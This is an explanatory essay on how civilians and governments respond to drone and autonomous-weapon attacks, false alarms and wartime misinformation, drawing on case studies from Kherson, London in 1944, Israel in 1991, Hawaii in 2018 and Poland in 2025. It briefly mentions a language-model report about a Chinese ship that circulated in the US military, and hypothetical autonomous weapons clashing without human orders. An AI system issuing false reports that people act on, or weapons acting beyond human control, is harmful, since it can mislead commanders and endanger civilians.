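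Fear of a second strike can stop people from helping the wounded. Villagers in Waziristan said they waited between half an hour and three hours before approaching a strike site. One humanitarian organisation made its staff wait six hours. The fear had some basis, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, confirmed 12 of the 18 reported attacks on rescuers and mourners that it investigated. In Ukraine, UN monitors counted at least 29 drone attacks on ambulances and emergency workers.

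An autonomous weapon could have the same effect even if nobody planned it. The V2U drones that left their route in May 2025 had reportedly detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians. An ambulance, a fire engine and a crowd around a damaged house would look much the same. People who cannot tell whether the software would attack such a scene will probably stay away from it.

Many people eventually leave. The population of Antonivka, a riverside suburb of Kherson, fell from 4,570 to 2,300 between May and December 2024. Truth Hounds' *Killzone* (2025) puts the remaining population at 20 to 50% of the pre-war figure in many settlements along the lower Dnipro. Shelling and the earlier occupation also drove people out, but in Antonivka 1,700 of the 4,000 people still there left in November and December, after the drone attacks intensified.

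### An attacker that cannot be appealed to

In October 2024 a 68-year-old man noticed a drone following his car near Kherson. He got out, pulled at his grey hair to show that he was old, and raised his hands. The pilot dropped a shell on him. He survived and described the attack to UN monitors. Others had assumed that no pilot would attack someone who was obviously unarmed, and were shocked to learn otherwise.

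Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine is more terrifying than a soldier because nobody can plead with it. The man in Kherson could see that pleading with a human pilot may be just as useless, but he had some reason to try. A person facing an autonomous drone would not know whether its software could recognize raised hands as a plea.

Other research suggests that a machine might do less psychological harm than a person who means to kill. In *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner gave volunteers electric shocks, and those who believed another person had chosen to shock them reported more pain. Fran Norris and colleagues (2002) reviewed studies of about 60,000 disaster victims. They found severe effects in 67% of the groups that had suffered mass violence, compared with 39% for technological accidents and 34% for natural disasters.

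An automated accident might therefore be easier to live with, if people believe it was an accident. But the groups in that review differed in many other ways, including how many people had died, and nobody has compared victims of piloted and autonomous drones. People may also see an autonomous drone as the enemy's weapon and attribute malice to the government that sent it.

### The V-1 attacks on London in 1944

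Eighty years ago, Londoners faced a weapon with nobody on board, the German V-1. It was a small jet aircraft carrying about 850 kilograms of explosive. An autopilot kept it on course, and a small propeller in the nose measured the distance flown and sent it into a dive when it had gone far enough to reach London. The V-1 could not select a target, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but it attacked the city without human control after launch.

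The first V-1s landed on 13 June 1944, and the main attack began two days later. At its height, about 100 a day crossed the English coast. They came at any hour and in any weather, whereas the German bombers of the Blitz in 1940 and 1941 had come mainly at night, so people could expect some rest by day. Sirens sounded so often that many people stopped going to the shelters. Businesses posted spotters on their roofs who raised the alarm only when a bomb was heading their way, the same job that Olha's neighbour does in Kherson.

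A V-1 made a loud throbbing noise that usually stopped as it began to dive, leaving about 12 seconds of silence before the explosion. George Orwell wrote in *Tribune* that anyone who heard one hoped the noise would continue, which meant hoping the bomb would fall on somebody else. He also mocked the common complaint that pilotless aircraft seemed unnatural, since a bomb dropped by an airman was no more natural. Evelyn Waugh, in his novel *Unconditional Surrender* (1961), compared the attacks to a plague and remarked that no enemy was risking his life in the air.

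V-1s killed about 6,200 people in Britain, mostly in and around London. Some 1.5 million people left the city that summer, many of them mothers and children in official evacuations. By late August, anti-aircraft guns with new radar and fuses were destroying most of the bombs before they arrived. The main attack ended in early September, when Allied troops overran the launch sites.

The V-2 rocket followed within days. It flew faster than sound, so people heard it only after it had exploded. Some Londoners found it harder to bear, as the rat experiments would suggest, but others preferred it because there was nothing to listen for and no point in worrying. A warning may help only when people can do something useful with it, and 12 seconds is barely enough time to get under a table.

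Fear did not cause the mass mental illness that experts had predicted. In 1938, London psychiatrists warned the government to prepare for three to four million psychiatric cases in the first six months of bombing. Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history of Britain's wartime social services, found no great increase in mental illness. *Examining terror management theory in Ukraine* cites similar reports from both world wars, but warns that censors may have played down the damage and that hospitals sometimes relabelled psychiatric cases. Even so, the absence of millions of patients is convincing, because censors could not have hidden that many.

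### The missile attacks on Israel in 1991

Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel in 18 attacks between 18 January and 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Israelis expected the missiles to carry nerve gas, but none did. The government had given people gas masks and syringes of atropine, an antidote that can make a healthy person ill. When a siren sounded, families put on their masks and sat in a room sealed with plastic sheeting and tape.

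Eric Karsenty and colleagues (1991) counted 1,059 people who came to Israeli emergency departments because of the attacks.

| Why they came | People |
|---|---|
| Injuries from the missiles | 234 |
| Acute anxiety | 544 |
| Atropine injected without any gas | 230 |
| Injuries on the way to a sealed room | 40 |
| Suffocation in a gas mask or a heart attack, both fatal | 11 |

Fear and protective measures accounted for 78% of the casualties and caused more deaths than the explosions, which killed about two people. Some of those who suffocated had apparently not opened the air inlet on their masks.

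The full number of deaths was probably higher. Jeremy Kark and colleagues (1995) found that 147 people died in Israel on 18 January, the day of the first attack, compared with about 93 on a normal day. Most of the extra deaths were from heart disease. They found no such increase on the days of later attacks, and hospitals saw far fewer anxiety cases as the weeks went on. The missiles kept coming, but people had learned that the missiles did not carry gas and seldom hit anyone.

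Acute anxiety often passes within hours, so the 544 people counted as anxiety cases did not necessarily become mentally ill. *Examining terror management theory in Ukraine* also cites a study of Israelis who already had panic disorder. They felt more anxious during the war, but alarms did not make their panic attacks more frequent.

The first hours of an automated clash could resemble 18 January 1991, when Iraqi missiles first hit Israel. People would know little about the weapons and might believe them capable of almost anything, having had no chance to learn otherwise. But Israelis feared gas in particular, and many of the casualties came from masks and syringes, which would be useless against drones. A government could cause similar casualties by hurriedly handing out unfamiliar protective equipment, but probably would not by telling people to go indoors and stay away from windows.

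### How many people become ill

*Mental Health Assessment of the Population* cites a World Health Organization estimate that one in five people who have lived in a conflict area in the past ten years has a mental health condition. The estimate includes mild conditions, and some of these people would have been ill without a war. Most people in such areas therefore have no mental health condition at any given time, though many are frightened, grieving or short of sleep.

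Estimates of how common mental disorders are in Ukraine vary widely. *Mental health in Ukraine in 2023* reports that 36.3% of 2,050 adults surveyed online in September 2023 screened positive for at least one of seven disorders. Generalised anxiety disorder was the most common, at 15.2%. *Mental health, coping strategies, and help-seeking behaviour* reports probable PTSD in 31% of a sample of only 100 adults. *Integrative Rehabilitation for War-Related Polytrauma* cites rates of 47 to 51% among older people in villages that Ukraine had recaptured. *The mental health impact of the ongoing Russian-Ukrainian war*, however, describes depression and anxiety as low six months into the invasion.

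Some of this variation is real, since people in a recaptured village have been through more than people in Lviv, but much of it comes from how the surveys were done. Questionnaires identify people who may have a disorder, some of whom a clinician would rule out. People who answer online surveys about their mental health may also be more distressed than those who ignore them. None of these surveys gives a separate rate for people under regular drone attack, so nobody can say how much more mental illness there is in Antonivka than in Kyiv.

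In *Mental Health of Residents of Ukraine Exposed to the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the war's effect by combining seven national surveys from 2015 to 2022, with 14,140 respondents. Suicidal thoughts were 2.2 percentage points more common in severely damaged areas than in moderately damaged ones, and feelings of helplessness were 4.9 points more common. These differences are modest, but both groups had lived through some damage, and the surveys ended before short-range drones became a leading danger to civilians.

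Many people get used to bombardment. John MacCurdy, a psychiatrist who studied the Blitz, explained in *The Structure of Morale* (1943) why most Londoners grew less afraid. People who are buried in rubble or lose a neighbour to a bomb are left badly shaken. But far more people hear the explosion from a few streets away and are unhurt, and each time this happens they become more confident that they will survive. Drone attacks in Kherson may weaken this effect. Residents told the Commission of Inquiry that everyone in the area knew someone a drone had targeted, so few can have felt that the attacks always happened to other people.

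Adaptation can also reverse. *Mental health and well-being among Ukrainian female university students* compares three surveys with a total of 3,467 responses. Fear of war, depression and burnout were lower in 2023 than in 2022, then rose markedly in 2024. The groups may have contained different students, but the pattern suggests that people may not keep adjusting for as long as a war lasts.

### Who is most at risk, and what helps

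People injured, bereaved or made homeless by an attack are generally at the highest risk. *Prevention and mitigation strategies for psychological disorders* also lists displacement and earlier mental illness as risk factors. In the 2023 survey, women screened positive for a disorder somewhat more often than men (39.0% compared with 33.8%), and people with greater money worries screened positive more often than those with fewer. An and colleagues found that severe damage affected wealthier, better-educated and younger people more. The findings on money worries and wealth are compatible, because someone who owned a house and a business may have lost more and acquired new money worries.

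Older people are especially at risk from drones because they often can't or won't move away. People over 60 make up a quarter of Ukraine's population but suffered 34% of the casualties from short-range drones. Those who stay may also lose their neighbours, bus service and doctor.

Reducing the danger helps people most. In Kherson, nets over roads, shelters at bus stops and warnings that people can act on help more than advice about staying calm. In 2007 Stevan Hobfoll and a large group of trauma specialists recommended that help after mass violence should make people feel safe, calm them, keep them connected to others, give them something useful to do and sustain hope. They based this partly on research and partly on experience, because researchers run few experiments during disasters.

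Counsellors should not make everyone talk through the event right away. Reviews of trials have found that a single session of this debriefing does not prevent PTSD and may make some people worse. Therapy that helps a patient to face the memory gradually works much better for those who are still ill weeks or months later, but many never get it. Only 15 of the 100 Ukrainians in the small survey had sought psychological help. At the Pakistani clinic, 220 of the 639 patients with a follow-up appointment came back.

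Psychological effects also differ between communities. Marc Gelkopf and colleagues (2012) compared the Israeli town of Sderot with nearby villages that faced similar attacks, after seven years of rocket fire from Gaza. People in Sderot had many more symptoms of trauma. The villages were closer-knit and better off, and the study could not fully separate the effects of those two advantages. Israel also had more experience than most countries in providing mental health care to civilians under attack. According to *The evolution of the emergency mental health system in Israel*, it began building these services in the 1980s because of attacks on its northern border.

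### One short clash or months of attacks

After a single attack, most people recover without treatment. Sandro Galea and colleagues surveyed residents of Manhattan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. About 7.5% had probable PTSD related to the attacks after one to two months, and 0.6% after six months. James Rubin and colleagues found substantial stress in 31% of Londoners within two weeks of the July 2005 bombings of the city's transport. Seven months later the figure was 11%. These figures are averages for whole cities, and people who had been on the trains or in the towers did much worse.

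Longer campaigns give people less chance to recover. In 2002, after 19 months of attacks on Israelis during the second Palestinian uprising, Avi Bleich and colleagues interviewed 512 adults. More than three-quarters had at least one symptom of traumatic stress, but only 9.4% met the criteria for PTSD, and most were still optimistic about their own future. These results are hopeful, but most of the 512 had never been at the scene of an attack, unlike many people in Kherson.

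The risk of physical harm also builds up over time. A hypothetical person with a one-in-2,000 chance of being hurt each day would have about a 0.35% chance of being hurt over a week and about a 14% chance over 300 days. A resident may therefore reasonably ignore the danger on any particular day and still be right to move away.

People with PTSD react to a past danger as if it were still present. People under daily attack are still in danger, so treatment cannot aim to persuade them that they are safe. Abu-Slaih makes this point about his patients in Gaza and proposes a separate diagnosis for their fears. His nineteen cases are too few to establish a new syndrome, but he is right that the usual categories fit badly.

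An automated clash might frighten people long after it ended. If two forces fought for ten minutes and then stopped, without any order to start or stop, residents would have no reason to think it was over. The New Yorkers and Londoners in those surveys soon learned who had attacked them and saw the authorities respond. After an unexplained clash, people might go on listening for drones for months. A government could help most by finding out what had gone wrong and switching off the weapons involved.

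## Fear, rumour and false reports away from the fighting

Most people in a country hit by an automated attack would never be in range of the weapons. They would hear about it from a phone alert, a video or a worried relative, and for the first hour they might not know whether they were in danger. Officials would have to deal with that alarm as well as the attack. The false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 gives an idea of how such alarm affects people even when there is no attack.

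### The false missile alert in Hawaii

North Korea had been testing long-range missiles, and Hawaii's emergency agency was practising its response to an attack. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, reconstructed the events of 13 January for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator.

At 8:05 a.m. a night-shift supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the words "this is not a drill", which belonged in a real alert. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not in the room.

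One of the three officers on duty later wrote that he had heard only the words saying it was not a drill. He picked the real alert from a menu that listed real and test messages together. A prompt then appeared for him to confirm his choice, worded the same as for tests, and he clicked yes. He refused to speak to Wiley, so Wiley could not judge whether he had really believed a missile was coming. The FCC accepted in its final report that he had, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

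| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Phones, televisions and radios tell people that a missile is coming and that they should take shelter |
| 8:10 | The agency tells Pacific Command there is no missile, which Pacific Command already knows |
| 8:12 | The agency stops the alert from spreading further, but people who have received it see nothing new |
| 8:19 | Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress for Hawaii, tweets that it is a false alarm |
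| 8:20 | The agency says the same on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the agency's message, having been delayed because he did not know his Twitter password |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction to phones |
| 8:30 | The agency calls the federal emergency agency, FEMA |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, televisions and radios |

The time of Gabbard's tweet comes from Government Technology's *Researchers to Use Hawaii Missile Alert Scare to Survey Social Media Trust*, and the rest from Wiley. Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, blame the delay on local officials' belief that they needed federal approval. But once the agency reached FEMA, the two agreed on the correction within 45 seconds. It took far longer for anyone to meet to discuss a correction (20 minutes) and to write and send one (14 minutes). The agency had rehearsed the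 alert for months without planning for a mistake.

A real missile would have arrived 12 to 15 minutes after the alert, so people who believed the warning would have expected to die at about the time the first tweets appeared. Three days later the Japanese broadcaster NHK also sent out a false report of a North Korean missile and corrected it in about five minutes. NHK had only its own website and app to correct, but its speed suggests that much of Hawaii's delay was avoidable.

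### What people did

*Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) surveyed residents, who volunteered through social media and email, about how they had responded to Hawaii's false missile alert. Most did not take shelter right away, according to *Don’t panic*, the University of Georgia's summary of the study. They looked for more information and watched what others were doing, which disaster researchers call milling. Nicole McGinnis of the FCC, however, had told senators that the alert caused "widespread panic" (McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*).

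Gissing and Avci appear to contradict this. In media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning, they counted 136 who took protective action. But that count includes people who called or texted others, and only 43 said they had tried to shelter in the building they were in. They also estimate that 64 may not have tried to check the alert. Neither sample is representative of people in Hawaii, because one consists of volunteers and the other of people interviewed by journalists, who prefer people with a story to tell.

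When researchers later asked people whether they had believed the alert at first, 28% said yes, 27% said no and 45% said they had been unsure. People judged it by what else they knew. In the media interviews, 36 people said they had trusted it because of the tension with North Korea, while four did nothing because they heard no sirens. These clues were sensible but could mislead. Sirens did sound in a few places, and some people took the warning on local television as confirmation, although the same mistaken click had triggered both that warning and the alert on their phones.

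People who wanted to follow the instructions often could not. Eighteen of those interviewed did not know where to shelter, and students at the University of Hawaii found the marked fallout shelters locked and went to classrooms instead. Some people behaved dangerously, including drivers who sped on the motorway.

People can also ignore an official alarm. In 2005 a mistaken alert called for the evacuation of all of Connecticut. Residents stayed where they were, and the most common reactions were to change the channel or look for confirmation elsewhere.

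### Why researchers doubt that crowds panic

Disaster researchers use "panic" more narrowly than "fear", to mean flight or other behaviour that is unreasonable given what people know at the time and usually shows no regard for others. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* notes that observers often apply the word afterwards, when they know more than the people involved did. It also cites case studies and reviews that found panic to be rare, and evidence from fires, earthquakes and hurricanes that survivors commonly help each other. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* draws the same conclusion from more than 50 years of research.

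Someone in Hawaii who cried, phoned her parents and hid in the bathroom was terrified, but by this definition she did not panic, because she did roughly what the alert had told her to do.

Exceptions occur mostly in packed places with few exits. In June 2017 a false alarm spread through a crowd watching a football match on a screen in Turin, and more than 1,500 people were injured as they fled. An explosion heard at a railway station might have the same effect, whether or not a drone caused it.

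Officials who expect panic may create the disorder they fear. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* gives the example of responders who avoid giving a clear fire warning to keep a crowd calm, which leaves people in danger for longer. People are also less likely to follow instructions that come without an explanation.

This research is reassuring, but most of it concerns people who share a place and can see each other. Someone at home with a phone cannot see how the neighbours are reacting, and may be following hundreds of frightened strangers instead. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a 2023 review, reports that solidarity after a catastrophe usually lasts only a few weeks, so cooperation might not survive a long series of unexplained attacks.

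### How long the fear lasted

Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver used Twitter to measure fear around Hawaii's false missile alert. They analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii, posted from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it (UC Irvine, *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert*). Tweets with words such as "afraid" or "worried" made up about 3% of the total on normal days and 8% on the day of the alert (Warren, 2019, *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*). Expressed anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the correction came, and the daily share of these tweets took about two days to settle.

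People whose tweets had contained no anxious words before the alert took 41 hours to settle, while those who had used some took 23. A small group who had used many became less anxious after the alert. Jones and Silver suggest that moderate past adversity may build resilience, and that the most anxious may have realised how much worse things could have been. The pattern could also be a statistical effect, since people with no anxious tweets could only go up, and people selected for an unusually anxious few weeks would probably have become less anxious anyway.

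Another weakness of the word counts is that someone who tweets two days later about how scared she was may no longer be scared. The jump on the day itself is convincing, but the two days of lingering anxiety may partly reflect people talking about their earlier fear.

*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions to an Errant Warning* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) examined 14,530 original tweets from the 38 minutes before a false missile alert was corrected and the 38 minutes after. Before the correction, people passed on the alert, asked whether it was real and said they were afraid. Afterwards, many were angry about the delay, complained that they had not known how to shelter from a missile, or asked how they could trust the next alert.

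The scare may have prompted some people to prepare for an emergency. Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues (2019), in *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert*, surveyed 209 residents of Oahu, Hawaii's most populous island. Those who had been more anxious were more likely to make an emergency plan afterwards and practise it. The sample was small and not random, and cautious people may both worry and plan more.

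### Watching an attack from far away

News coverage of a real attack can keep people frightened long after they know they are safe. *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) reports a survey of 4,675 Americans two to four weeks after the attack in April 2013. The average stress symptom score was 43. People who had spent six or more hours a day on coverage of the bombings in the first week scored about 16 points higher than those who had spent less than an hour and a half, after adjustment for earlier mental illness and other differences. Direct exposure to the bombings added only about six points.

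The heavy viewers were also nine times as likely to have high acute stress, though only about 4.5% of all respondents did.

The comparison with direct exposure is weaker than it sounds, because only 53 of the about 449 respondents counted as directly exposed had been at or near the bombings. Most of the others had someone close to them who was there. So the study does not show that watching television is worse than being near a bomb, although the same researchers come close to saying so in a later review, *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024).

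The Boston study cannot establish that the news caused the stress, as Silver told The Conversation in *Media more stressful for some than witnessing Boston bombs*, because frightened people also look for more news. The later review describes a cycle in which heavy exposure to news of one tragedy predicts more distress, which in turn predicts heavier exposure to news of the next. Frequently seeing bloody images was also linked to worse symptoms six months after the Boston bombings, regardless of how many hours of coverage people had watched.

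*Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring* (Yamin, Lev-Ari and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Israel after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The study left out people who had been forced from their homes, and anyone who had been injured or abducted or had a close relative injured, killed or abducted. Of the 2,341 people who remained, 22.9% screened positive for PTSD seven to eight weeks after the attack. The rate was 7.7% among people who had watched no news and no gory videos in the first week, and 31.7% among those who had watched more than eight hours of news a day and at least five such videos.

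Some of that gap probably existed before the attack. In a separate group the researchers had followed for years, people who later screened positive had reported more stress and worse moods in the week before 7 October. Israel was also at war throughout, so even people far from the massacres had reason to fear for themselves.

People's distress seems to depend on what coverage they see and how they come across it, as well as how much they see. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* found that people were less distressed in periods with more coverage of the Boston Marathon around the anniversary of the bombing, when much of that coverage was positive. Dann and Gueron-Sela (2026), in *Media News Engagement and Parent–Child Well-being during Regional Conflict*, cite a study of the war in Ukraine in which people who came across war news without looking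 for it had worse stress symptoms than those who had sought it out. People often see videos from attack drones without looking for them, because social media apps play them automatically.

### Planes, stars and drones

An alarm also changes what people notice. In 1954, after newspapers in Washington state reported vandals damaging windscreens, people in and around Seattle reported small pits in about 3,000 windscreens. Some blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. The sociologists Nahum Medalia and Otto Larsen (1958) studied the episode. The usual explanation is that the pits were ordinary wear that people hadn't noticed until they started examining their windscreens.

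In November 2024, New Jersey residents began reporting large drones at night, some near a military research site. By mid-December the FBI had received more than 5,000 reports, of which about 100 seemed worth following up. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen a mixture of lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars. Larry Hogan, a former governor of Maryland, posted a video of what he thought were dozens of drones above his house, but viewers recognised the constellation Orion in it.

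At night, it is easy to mistake a plane for a drone. A small light nearby is hard to tell from a big one far away, and a plane flying straight towards an observer seems to hover. New Jersey has more than nine million people. If one in a thousand made this mistake and reported it once, the authorities would receive more than 9,000 false reports.

Senator Andy Kim went out with local police and posted videos of lights he thought might be drones. Two days later, after a pilot helped him compare the sightings with flight data, he said most were almost certainly planes. Other politicians did more to spread alarm. Congressman Jeff Van Drew said the drones came from an Iranian "mothership" off the coast, which the Pentagon denied, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, said the government should explain the drones or shoot them down. Some residents pointed lasers at aircraft, which can blind pilots.

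When armed forces act on false reports, people can die even if no enemy is present. In February 1942, less than three months after Pearl Harbor, gunners in Los Angeles fired more than 1,400 shells because they mistakenly believed Japanese aircraft were attacking. Several people died in traffic accidents or of heart attacks during the alarm.

European airports had a similar wave of drone sightings in autumn 2025. Copenhagen closed for nearly four hours on 22 September, and Munich closed twice in two days in early October. Denmark's prime minister called the Copenhagen incident an attack on critical infrastructure and would not rule out Russia. The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the website Dronewatch later reviewed about 60 incidents from that autumn and found no public evidence of a drone in most of them.

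That does not mean there were no drones, since many airports had poor detection equipment and a drone that flies away leaves nothing behind. Europeans also had better reason for suspicion than people in New Jersey. Closing an airport is usually sensible, because a false alarm wastes only time and money, while ignoring a real drone risks a crash. But each closure makes the news and prompts more people to watch the sky.

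### The Russian drones over Poland

In the early hours of 10 September 2025, twelve days before Copenhagen airport closed, about 20 Russian drones did enter Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several of them. Nobody died, but four Polish airports closed, including Warsaw's main one.

Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Belarus, which some of the drones had crossed, said that jamming had sent them off course. Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not.

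Jamming does send drones astray, but 20 in one night are hard to explain that way. Most of the drones Poland recovered were cheap decoys without warheads. A deliberate test of Poland's defences fits both facts better than an accident or an attempt to kill people, though the public evidence does not prove it.

The Polish government handled the first hours well. Tusk spoke to parliament that morning and gave a provisional count of the drones. He said that Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War, but that there was no reason to say it was on the brink of war. He asked NATO for consultations, which commit the allies only to talk. His government did not retaliate, even though it had accused Russia of acting deliberately, so leaders can hold back without treating an incident as an accident.

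The Polish government was less careful about a damaged house in the village of Wyryki, which early reports blamed on a drone. A week later the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that a faulty missile from a Polish F-16 had hit it. Tusk answered that Russia was responsible for everything that had happened that night. This was a fair moral point, but the government could have told people about the missile before the newspaper did.

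False accounts were already circulating. Res Futura, a Polish group that monitors social media, found that 38% of the comments it examined blamed Ukraine for the drones and 34% blamed Russia. The comments were not a representative sample of public opinion, and some probably came from fake accounts, but anyone reading them for reassurance that day would have found little agreement about who had sent the drones.

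### False images in two conflicts

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, much of the false news came from established media and governments. On the night of 8 May, several Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi and that Pakistan's army chief had been arrested. Pakistan's government posted a clip from the video game *Arma 3* as real combat footage.

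A faked video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. According to Bellingcat, it had about 700,000 views before a correction appeared beneath it, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, examined 437 misleading posts on X and found that only 73 carried a note from other users correcting them.

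Keating thinks false reports pushed both countries towards more aggressive positions. The reports may have made compromise more embarrassing, but there is no public evidence that a fake changed a military decision. The governments agreed to a ceasefire less than two days after the wildest television reports. Leaders had their own intelligence and knew what their own forces had done.

Fake videos spread more widely a month later, during the war between Israel and Iran. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that the three most popular had more than 100 million views between them. View counts don't measure belief, though, and many viewers may have scrolled past the videos or recognised them as fake.

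In the 2026 war against Iran, the false report that came closest to causing a new conflict was the language-model report about a Chinese ship, which circulated inside the US military and did not need to reach the public to be dangerous. The war also showed how fakes can discredit real evidence. Trump's suggestion that the images of missile fragments from Minab might be AI-generated sounded plausible because people had seen convincing fakes. After an automated attack, a government could make the same claim about photographs of wreckage from its own weapons.

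Some fake reports have briefly changed behaviour. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented news story about an Israeli threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. In May 2023 American share prices dipped by about 0.3% after an apparently AI-generated picture showed an explosion near the Pentagon. Prices recovered within minutes, once the local fire department had denied that there was an explosion.

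### How alarm reaches the people in charge

The false missile alarm in Hawaii hardly affected the people who could have started a war, because Pacific Command knew from its own sensors that nothing had been launched. A drone attack would be harder to rule out, because small drones fly low, radars miss many of them, and some of the first reports would come from the public.

The danger is that leaders treat a flood of sightings as evidence of a second attack. In the surprise-attack game, A's leader put the chance of a real attack at 57%, based on 60 attacks and 45 malfunctions. Suppose he then hears that people in other cities are reporting drones. Such reports might follow 95% of real attacks, but judging by New Jersey, it would be reasonable to expect them after 90% of malfunctions too, because frightened people watch the sky more. Reports would then follow 57 real attacks and about 40 malfunctions,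 so his estimate should rise only to 58 or 59%.

If a leader wrongly assumes that such reports follow only 20% of malfunctions, he will count 57 attacks against nine malfunctions, and his estimate of the chance of an attack will jump to 86%. These numbers are invented, but the mistake would be easy to make, since his advisers may be seeing the same videos as everyone else.

Alarm can also take up leaders' time without changing what they believe. Hawaii's agency spent part of the 38 minutes answering anxious callers, and its lines were so busy that some calls failed. A president whose opponents are already on television demanding retaliation may feel he has to announce something by the evening, even though the military situation would allow him to wait for the inspectors. If people rush to shelters, the other government may wonder whether their leaders are preparing them for a war those leaders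 intend to start. Cold War planners had the same worry about evacuating cities. There is no well-documented case of any of this involving autonomous weapons, so how much time a leader would lose is a guess.

### Warnings and corrections that work

Hawaii changed its procedures within weeks. Two officers had to approve every alert and test, supervisors had to be told about drills, and the agency wrote a correction message in advance. McGinnis recommended using separate software for tests and real alerts, and sending corrections through the same systems as the mistaken alert. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security wanted alert software to let officers preview and cancel messages, as AP's *Hawaii's false missile alert leads to new recommendations* reported.

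A check by a second officer would have stopped the alert in Hawaii, because the others in the room had heard the word "exercise". This check would help much less if a detection system mistook a flock of birds for drones, since both officers would be looking at the same screen. In that case, the second check should come from another sensor or from someone who can see that part of the sky.

Making warnings faster and more reliable also spreads false alarms further. Some broadcasters in Hawaii did not pass on the false alert because they had not set their equipment to forward it automatically. McGinnis told senators that this was being fixed. The fix is right for a real missile attack, but it means the next false alert would reach more people.

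Warnings work better when they say what to do. Murthy and colleagues recommend clear instructions, but people must also be able to follow them, and in Hawaii people found shelters locked. DeYoung and colleagues' respondents wanted confirmation from several sources, so DeYoung recommends sending warnings through more than one channel. This makes true warnings more believable, but also false ones if nobody checks them before they go out.

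DeYoung says that people generally keep heeding alarms after a false one, although her respondents in Hawaii said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a missile warning. Hawaii has had real tsunamis, so people there have seen tsunami warnings come true.

Officials take a greater risk by staying silent than by admitting uncertainty. When about 3,400 American students were trapped in a campus lockdown, rumours spread during 90 minutes without official updates, and students who had heard more of them were more distressed. Hawaii's officials knew within three minutes that their missile alert was false. After an automated clash, officials might not know for days who had fired first or whether more drones were waiting with their radios off. They could still tell people which districts to avoid, what remained unknown and when the next message would come, and then send that message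 on time even if they had learned nothing new.

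## What governments change afterwards

Once officials know roughly what happened, their government can restrict its weapons, change the procedures around them, deny that anything went wrong, or carry on as before. The number of deaths does not reliably predict which it will choose. Enemy fire killed one American in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and within eight months the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent misunderstandings. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and the only agreement that followed between the United States and Iran was a financial settlement.

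### When a disaster changes policy

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the theory in *After Disaster* (1997), adds that the event has to be rare, the harm has to fall on a particular place or group, and the public has to learn of it at almost the same time as officials do. If officials know first, they can settle on their own account before anyone else has one.

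It takes more than attention to change policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that governments act when people recognise a problem, someone already has a workable proposal, and politicians have a reason to adopt it. He called such a moment a policy window, and it usually closes quickly.

The US Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. By August 1990 it had passed a law, based mostly on old proposals, that made shipowners pay more and required new tankers to have double hulls. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more policy than hurricanes did because seismologists and engineers lobbied together for their proposals, while no comparable group of experts lobbied for hurricane policy. After nuclear accidents, the industry and its opponents mostly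 repeated what they had said before.

Politically, military AI looks more like nuclear power than like earthquakes, because it has organised supporters and opponents who could both cite the same accident. Armed forces also hold most of the evidence. If the weapon belonged to an enemy, people might see the deaths as a reason to get better weapons rather than as a failure of the technology.

Birkland's theory applies less well to a clash between two hostile states. He studied domestic disasters in the United States, where one legislature can pass a law that binds everyone, whereas hostile states have no common legislature. Focusing events are also easier to recognise in hindsight, because people forget the disasters after which nothing changed.

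Even when policy changes, a later government can reverse it. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 and journalists investigated other strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian deaths and hired staff to carry it out. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began cutting those jobs.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and sent warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Sailors reported that the plane was diving towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing. The captain fired two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff.

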